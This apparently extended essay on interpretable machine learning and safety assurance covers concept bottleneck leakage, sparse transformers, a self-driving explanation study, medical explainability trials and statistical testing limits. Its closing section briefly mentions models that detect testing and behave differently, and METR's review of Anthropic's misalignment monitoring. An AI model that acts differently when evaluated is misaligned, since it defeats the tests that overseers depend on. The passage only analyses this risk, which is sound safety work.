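Rudin's example is the prototype network. During training, it selects parts of images as typical of each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new photograph, it measures how similar parts of the photograph are to these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. The final sum is readable and faithful, but an ordinary network computes the similarities, so a person can see that the model matched two patches without knowing which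 features it matched.

Rudin also claims that an interpretable model would have exposed the shortcut in the pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues studied. That seems too strong. A prototype of a metal token would have revealed the shortcut, but most other parts of the NIH images also identified their source. A prototype of ordinary-looking ribs could therefore have identified the source without revealing the shortcut.

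Concept bottleneck models pass everything through a layer of named concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the modern version in 2020, using training images labelled with both the concepts and the final answer. One part of the model predicts the concepts, such as "fluid in the lungs", and another part uses only those predictions to give the answer. A doctor who disagrees about the fluid can change that prediction and see what answer the model then gives. In the researchers' tests, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary network at grading arthritis in knee X-rays and somewhat less accurate at identifying bird species.

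The layer is supposed to pass on only the concepts, but it can leak other information because the concept scores are usually decimals. Suppose a network gives "fluid in the lungs" a score of 0.90 when there is fluid and 0.99 when there is fluid and also a metal tag. The second part of the model multiplies the score by 20, subtracts 19 and converts the result from log-odds to a probability. The predicted risk of illness is then 27% without the tag and 69% with it. A doctor who looks at the concept layer sees "fluid: present" both times and has no reason to suspect that the tag affected the prediction.

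If developers train both parts together to get the final answer right, training will tend to use any spare capacity in the scores, even if nobody intends it. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes that capacity, and the risk in the example becomes 73% with or without the tag. But if the named concepts don't cover everything relevant to the diagnosis, rounding also removes legitimate information and accuracy falls. When a concept model matches a black box, some of its accuracy may have come from leaked information, so it is worth checking whether it still matches with rounded scores.

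### Language models with most connections removed

The accuracy gap is much wider for language. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) measured it at OpenAI by training small language models in which almost every weight is zero. A neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and superposition makes those connections hard to interpret. Limiting each neuron to a handful of connections leaves much less room for superposition.

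After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each table to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 small tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. For each task, they then deleted as much of the model as they could while it still performed well. The part left was about 16 times smaller than the part left in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well overall.

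The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

A second circuit better shows how readability can help find defects. It determines whether a list in the code is nested inside another list, so that the model closes it with the right number of brackets. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text. Anyone who knows this can predict two mistakes. A very long list should dilute the average and make the model omit a bracket, and stray brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make it add one. Both predictions were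 right. Long lists also caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability, so reading the sparse model exposed a weakness in unreadable models too.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They expect some of this inefficiency to be reduced, but think sparse models will probably never match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The main reason for optimism is that larger models had a better tradeoff between ability and readability.

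The result isn't fully readable either. The researchers chose three simple-looking circuits to study closely, and each still took about a day. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced it without already knowing the task. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

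Since replacing large models this way isn't feasible, Gao and colleagues tried using a sparse model to help interpret an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with translators between their activations at every layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that a sparse companion could be trained only on a narrow, important subject, such as deception.

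Barez and colleagues list other ways to restrict a model. Some training methods limit how many features are active or how much attention each word receives, while Kolmogorov–Arnold networks put a learned curve on every connection, rather like a GAM with many layers. In 2025 Chung-En Sun and colleagues built language models with a concept layer. Their text classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but classifying text is much easier than generating it.

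### A worked trade-off

Developers who know the difference in accuracy still have to decide whether a readable model is worth the extra errors. Suppose an opaque model is right 94% of the time in tests and a readable one 92%. Over 10,000 cases, the opaque model should make 600 errors and the readable one 800, a difference of 200.

Now suppose the opaque model has a hidden fault that cuts its accuracy to 60% on some group of patients, and that the test missed this because the shortcut still worked on the test data. If the group makes up a share $s$ of the cases, the number of errors is

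$$10{,}000 \times \big[0.06(1-s) + 0.40s\big] = 600 + 3{,}400s.$$

This reaches 800 when $s = 200/3{,}400$, or about 5.9%.

| Share of cases in the affected group | Errors by the opaque model | Errors by the readable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 800 |
| 2% | 668 | 800 |
| 5.9% | 800 | 800 |
| 10% | 940 | 800 |

The last column assumes that the readable model would have learned the same fault, that somebody would have noticed it, and that removing it cost no accuracy. The evidence from people who examine models makes the second of these doubtful. If reviewers find the fault with probability $q$, and otherwise the readable model also falls to 60% on the group, its expected number of errors is $800 + 3{,}200s(1-q)$. The two models then break even at

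$$s = \frac{200}{200 + 3{,}200q}.$$

This gives 5.9% again when $q = 1$ and 11% when $q = 0.5$. Four in 11 of Kaur's data scientists found the fault in the age column. If reviewers did only that well, the group would have to include about 15% of all cases before the readable model did better.

The opaque model's developers might also find the fault, for example by testing the model at a second hospital, so readability makes up for lower accuracy only when it exposes faults that other checks miss. If the developers had a 50% chance of finding and removing the fault, while the readable model's reviewers were certain to, the break-even share would be about 12%.

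The size of the accuracy gap matters just as much. If reviewers always find the fault, a readable model that is only half a percentage point less accurate, as a good GAM might be on tabular loan data, is the better choice once the affected group exceeds 1.5% of cases. If the readable model is 10 percentage points less accurate, the group has to exceed 29% of cases, and a fault that large would be hard to overlook in any model.

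## Explanations and assurance in safety-relevant systems

In driving, medicine and aviation, somebody has to show that a system is safe enough before people depend on it. Engineers call the evidence and reasoning behind such a claim "assurance". Explanations could help by revealing faults that tests miss. Most research on explaining self-driving cars has used simulators, but in 2026 a team published results from a real car.

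### A road test of concept explanations

A self-driving car's planner takes in a description of the surroundings and outputs a path for the car to follow. If the planner is a neural network and the car brakes for no visible reason, the safety driver and the engineers may not know why. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) to explain such a planner. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described the method in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the final version in September 2026.

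CW-Net is close to a concept bottleneck model, but the researchers add the concepts to a network that has already learned to drive:

1. Keep the trained planner fixed up to its last internal summary of the scene.
2. Train a concept layer to turn that summary into scores for named concepts, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle".
3. Replace the planner's last layer with a new one that receives only these scores, and train it to imitate the original planner's decisions.
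4. While the car drives, show the active concepts to the person behind the wheel.

The new last layer receives only the scores, so they are a step in calculating the path, whereas a heat map could be wrong without affecting the car. But the explanation describes the new planner, and the original one might decide differently in some situations. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account of the work, reports that driving performance differed by less than 1% in a comparison with leading planners. This is a good sign for ordinary traffic, but an average over many scenes is much weaker evidence about the rare ones in which planners fail.

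The team tested CW-Net with an earlier, experimental planner that had known gaps. In one incident, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. The display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist. Tomov attributes this error to the planner's training data.

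In another case, the car consistently stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed the planner had responded to the cyclist. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the planner was not properly set up to detect the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. The car stopped only because a separate emergency braking procedure took over when it got too close to the cyclist. Other parts of the car had detected the cyclist correctly, as Tomov points out, but the planner didn't base its decisions on that information. After seeing the explanations, the driver became more careful around the cyclist.

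The car's correct behaviour had hidden this defect. A tester who recorded only whether the car stopped would have passed the planner even though it failed every time. Testers could also have found the fault without an explanation, by checking a log of which system had applied the brakes.

An incident with parked cars is weaker evidence for the method because the team used a version of CW-Net that ran alongside the planner and did not determine its decision. The displayed concepts were therefore closer to a post hoc explanation, and the car would have done the same thing if they had been wrong.

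A few incidents can show that explanations sometimes correct a driver's beliefs, but not how often. Kenny and colleagues therefore also ran an online study with 120 people, using driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. MIT News reports that explanations made non-experts significantly better at predicting what the car would do. How well people predict the car's behavior is a more useful measure than how much they trust it, because a driver who trusted this planner around cyclists would have been worse off.

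### How far to trust the concepts

In the 2024 preprint, the concept layer had an accuracy of 54% and a precision of 23%. Precision is the share of reported concepts that are present, so more than three quarters of the reports were false alarms. MIT News says a training set of 130 million labelled examples made the concepts accurate, but does not say how accurate they were.

Low precision matters more for some uses than for others, because a false alarm can arise in two ways that look the same on the display. The planner may have misread the scene, as it did after the researchers removed the cone. The concept was then wrong about the road, since there was no stopped vehicle, but it correctly explained the braking. Or the concept layer may have mislabeled what the planner registered, which would mislead the driver about the planner.

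A missing concept is just as ambiguous. If "close to cyclist" stays off while a cyclist is in view, the planner may be ignoring the cyclist, or it may be taking the cyclist into account without the concept layer showing it. In Motional's test, the researchers resolved this ambiguity through follow-up analyses, which traced the braking to the backup system. With a concept layer this weak, developers should treat the display as a source of hypotheses and test them by changing the scene, as the team did with the cone, but a driver with two seconds to react can't run such tests.

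### Whether the displayed concepts drive the decision

Even a correctly named concept may not be what made the car act as it did, because a concept's score carries more information than its name. In the earlier example of a concept model for X-rays, a score of 0.99 instead of 0.90 for "fluid in the lungs" also signaled the presence of a metal tag. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this leakage occurs in CW-Net's design in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*. Julie Shah of MIT, one of the CW-Net paper's two senior authors, also worked on this study.

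Their main test is a simulation in which one aircraft has to keep its position behind another. The simulation has two pairs of concepts: "lead pursuit" or "lag pursuit", and "climb" or "dive". Exactly one concept from each pair is present at any time.

1. Take two sets of situations that differ in one respect, for example climbing in one set and diving in the other, with lead pursuit in both.
2. Build mixtures in which some concept scores come from the first set and the rest from the second.
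3. Switch one score at a time from its value in the first set to its value in the second, and record how much the steering command changes.
4. Do the same for the other pair, and look only at the effects of scores whose labels did not change. Work out what share of the total comes from concepts that are present.

"Lag pursuit" is absent from both sets in this example, so its exact score should not affect the steering, but in CW-Net it often did. The network identified the concepts correctly 91% of the time for one pair and 98% for the other, yet the concepts that were present accounted for only 50% of the effect, as expected if it were spread evenly over all four. A pilot who read only the concepts that were present would have missed about half of what was influencing the aircraft. In a car-racing game with three concepts, the one that was present accounted for 33% of the effect, again an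 even share.

The bird classifier in the same paper, a standard concept bottleneck model, has the same problem as CW-Net. It predicted 112 attributes, such as a yellow belly, with 98% accuracy, but 58% of the effect on its answers came from attributes labelled absent.

Rountree and colleagues propose a successor, the Causal Concept Wrapper Network or CCW-Net. It can represent each concept as a list of numbers instead of a single score. The overall size of the list indicates whether the concept is present, and the pattern within it indicates in what way. If the concept is absent, the list shrinks towards zero, and a list of zeros contributes nothing to the output. Training also adds penalties in three situations:

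- altering an absent concept changes the output;
- the present concepts, added together, fail to reproduce the expert's action;
- the separate contributions of the concepts do not add up to the whole.

With these changes, the present concepts accounted for 94.5% of the effect in the aircraft simulation and 89.8% in the racing game. Most of the improvement came from the new architecture, since the figures were already 88.1% and 87.5% without the penalties. The new network imitated the expert about as accurately as CW-Net in the aircraft simulation but less accurately in the racing game, where its average squared error was 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for CW-Net. Both networks could still complete the course.

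In another experiment relevant to certifying such a system, the researchers corrupted 10% of the concept labels in the aircraft data. The share of the effect carried by present concepts fell from 97% to 72%, but concept accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed the drop.

These were small simulated tasks with three or four concepts, so the results don't prove that the display in Motional's car was misleading. They do undermine the simplest argument for trusting it, that the concepts must explain the decision because it is computed from them. The decision is computed from scores, and developers have to measure how closely each score matches the concept it is named after.

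### Proven accuracy as a substitute in medicine

Doctors and philosophers disagree about whether a well-tested system needs an explanation. Those who think it doesn't point to existing medical practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still give lithium to stabilise mood without knowing for certain why it works. Experience and trials showed that the drugs helped.

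Plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong. On this view, a hospital that chooses a readable but less accurate model accepts more missed diagnoses in exchange for a feeling of understanding. Regulators should instead approve each model for the specific decisions on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses.

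In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to build justified trust, provide transparency or reduce bias when a doctor has to make a decision about an individual patient. They recommend rigorous validation on data from both the original source and elsewhere, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

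Rudin also has a low opinion of post hoc explanations, but would use a readable model wherever one is about as accurate as a black box. Validation data can have the same faults as the training data, as they would have for the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk. Reading the model exposed that fault without harming anyone, whereas a trial in which the model decided whom to send home would have exposed it only by endangering asthmatics.

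Defenders of validation can correctly reply that the pneumonia model was accurate for the task it was trained on, and that the mistake would have been to use it for another. But the researchers realised this in the 1990s because they had seen the rule about asthma. Telling people to use a model only for the decisions it was validated for helps only if they notice when they are making a different decision.

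The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because a drug's chemistry is the same in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs change when a hospital buys a new scanner or alters its records. One successful trial therefore gives less lasting assurance for a model than for a drug, and hospitals have to repeat the validation. They don't always validate a model thoroughly even once. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) cites a sepsis prediction model that was already in clinical use when an external validation measured its AUC at 0.63, not far above guessing.

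### A black box that passed a large trial

Breast screening provides the best evidence that testing can justify the use of an opaque model. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by software. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software as a convolutional neural network, the usual kind for images. The software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists advice.

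Sánchez collects the results from the trial's three reports. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Screening can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the last report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), counted cancers that came to light between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's standard for showing that the software was no worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

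The trial is much stronger evidence than a held-out test because the researchers followed real patients and counted the cancers that screening had missed. A model that only reproduced radiologists' past mistakes would not have scored well. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many harmless cancers were treated.

It also can't rule out a fault that affects only a small group. About 53,000 women had screening with the software, and roughly eight in every 1,000 had a cancer that screening found or that appeared later. Suppose the network fails on the 1% of women who have some unusual feature, such as a particular implant. That group would include about 530 women and four cancers. If the network missed all four, the overall results would barely change, and nobody could distinguish the failure from bad luck. An explanation might help reveal the fault if someone looked at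 mammograms from this group.

### What explanations add for doctors

Studies in which doctors use explanations have been less encouraging. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each clinician judged 65 images at each of three stages, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and an explanation. The explanations compared parts of the image with similar parts of training images, as a prototype network does.

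The model's predictions cut the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3, but this improvement was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with explanations than without them. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as how experienced they were, predicted who would benefit. Explanations slightly increased clinicians' confidence in their own estimates but did not significantly change their trust in the model.

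With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. A larger study of melanoma, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), found one. With the model's predictions alone, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9%, and adding explanations raised it to 82.7%. But the effect again varied widely between individuals, as 34 of the dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

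These studies bear on an argument for readable models that doesn't depend on finding defects. A doctor who can't tell why a model made a prediction may accept it when it is wrong and reject it when it is right, so a less accurate model that doctors use well could lead to better care than a more accurate one they use badly. The ultrasound study confirms that people can waste a model's accuracy. The model's average error was 9.4 days, and clinicians who saw its predictions had an average error 6.3 days larger than if they had copied them. Adding this kind of explanation reduced their error by at most 1.4 days.

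Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable, and just six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the model got wrong. Two of those found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the two that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the deliberately wrong outputs. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to make clinicians stop and think, for instance by presenting arguments for competing diagnoses.

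The evidence in that review is thin. A typical study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 45 physicians received a model's predictions with heat maps during real work in an emergency department and did not change their diagnoses. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, likewise found that explanations varied in their effects and occasionally made doctors more willing to accept incorrect advice.

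All this supports Ghassemi and colleagues on the question they addressed, whether today's explanations help a doctor with an individual patient. It is much weaker evidence about whether explanations help developers find faults before release. A developer can compare explanations for thousands of patients and test each suspicion, while a doctor usually has only a few minutes to consider one explanation for one patient.

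### What standards and law require

Regulators and standards bodies require developers to justify a claim of safety, and they accept several kinds of evidence. They mostly don't insist on a model that people can follow.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 for machine-learning systems that assist pilots or share tasks with them. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and provide explanations suited to the people who need them. The agency accepts that it may be impossible to understand a model's inner workings well enough, in which case the applicant has to reduce the remaining risk by other means.

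ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from two international standards bodies, covers AI in functions that keep machinery safe. It sorts AI technology by how far existing safety methods apply to it. A short decision tree might go through the same checks as ordinary software. For a neural network, engineers usually have to identify the properties that matter and find additional ways to show that the network has them. If they can't, the report gives them no basis for relying on the network alone. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, extends the established standards for road vehicles to AI. Manufacturers use it to build a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, with evidence about the data, the tests and the car's performance after sale.

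Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to explain. Providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may be dangerous. They have to include information that helps explain individual outputs only "where applicable". A hospital could therefore receive a well-documented system whose computation nobody can follow. Cars and aircraft mostly come under their own safety legislation, so Article 13 does not apply to them directly.

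The EU AI Act originally required most high-risk AI systems to comply by August 2026, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, to comply by August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Substitutes for an explanation

Developers who can't explain a model can limit where it operates. A robotaxi company might restrict its cars to one district in dry weather, and a hospital might use a model only with the scanner that produced its training images. These limits exclude many unfamiliar inputs, but they don't remove shortcuts the model has learned. The hypothetical tag detector is 95% accurate at the first hospital, so confining it there would appear to work. The detector would then fail when the ward stopped using tags, with no change in the scanner or patients to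 alert anyone to the problem.

A runtime monitor checks the model while it is in use. It may compare each input with the training data and reject those that look too different, or check each output against a rule, such as a minimum distance between a car's path and any obstacle. The monitor can work without information about how the model reached its output, but it needs a rule that separates good outputs from bad ones. Such a rule is easier to write for collisions than for diagnoses. Hospitals need a diagnostic model because nobody can write a short program that checks whether a patient is ill.

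When a monitor detects a problem, a simple backup can take over. The emergency braking that saved the cyclist is a good example, because people can read and test a braking rule far more easily than a neural network. The safety of the combination depends on how often both parts fail together. Suppose a planner fails in one of every 1,000 encounters with cyclists and the backup fails in one of every 1,000 emergencies. If the failures are independent, both fail in one encounter in a million. But suppose that a tenth of the planner's failures occur because of glare on a camera that the backup also uses, and that the backup then fails too. The combined rate is

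$$0.001 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.001) \approx 0.0001,$$

or one in 10,000, which is 100 times worse. To know how much a backup is worth, engineers need to know what makes the planner fail, and opacity makes that harder to find out.

A backup can also hide the defect it protects against. Each time Motional's car stopped for the cyclist, an observer had more reason to trust the planner. Engineers can avoid this by counting every backup intervention as a planner failure, even when no harm results. They can then treat a sudden rise in interventions as a warning before anyone gets hurt.

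### How much testing can prove

The remaining substitute is statistical testing, in which developers run the system many times and count the failures. If each trial is independent and the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%. For large $n$,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

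After 300 trials without a failure, the developers can be 95% confident that the system fails less than 1% of the time. After 3,000, the bound falls to 0.1%. If one of $n$ trials fails, the bound is about $4.7/n$ instead of $3/n$.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3,000,000,000 |

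The last row is roughly what aviation demands. Designers of large airliners aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure of a system in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Even 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take 340 years. For conventional systems, engineers instead analyse the design, working out how each part can fail and calculating how often several would fail together. They can't do this for a network whose computation nobody can follow, so opacity hinders assurance more for very rare failures than for common ones.

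The bound also depends on assumptions that are easy to break. Three hundred runs past the same cyclist on the same track are not 300 independent trials, and they are little evidence of how the system will respond to a child on a scooter. Retraining the model creates a new system, so strictly speaking the count starts again. Testing may also miss a fault that appears only under a rare condition. If the condition occurs in one trial in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 trials will never include it.

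Developers must also be clear about what they are counting. If Motional's car had stopped for 300 different cyclists, the calculation would have put the collision rate below 1%. That conclusion would have been valid for the car with its backup, but the planner's own failure rate could still have been 100%.

### When limited capability provides the assurance

These methods work poorly for general-purpose language models. People use the models for such varied tasks that developers can hardly define their operating conditions, and no simple rule can recognise every harmful answer. If a model can detect that it is being tested, its test behaviour may not represent its behaviour in use, which undermines the $3/n$ calculation however many trials the developers run.

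METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. It assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

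METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Limited capability can be a sound basis for assurance. A car that can't exceed walking pace is unlikely to kill anyone even if its planner is defective, and engineers can know this without understanding the planner. Engineers can keep a car that slow, but AI companies are working to make their models more capable. As they succeed, the argument from limited capability weakens, and they will need stronger safeguards or a better understanding of their models to provide the same assurance.
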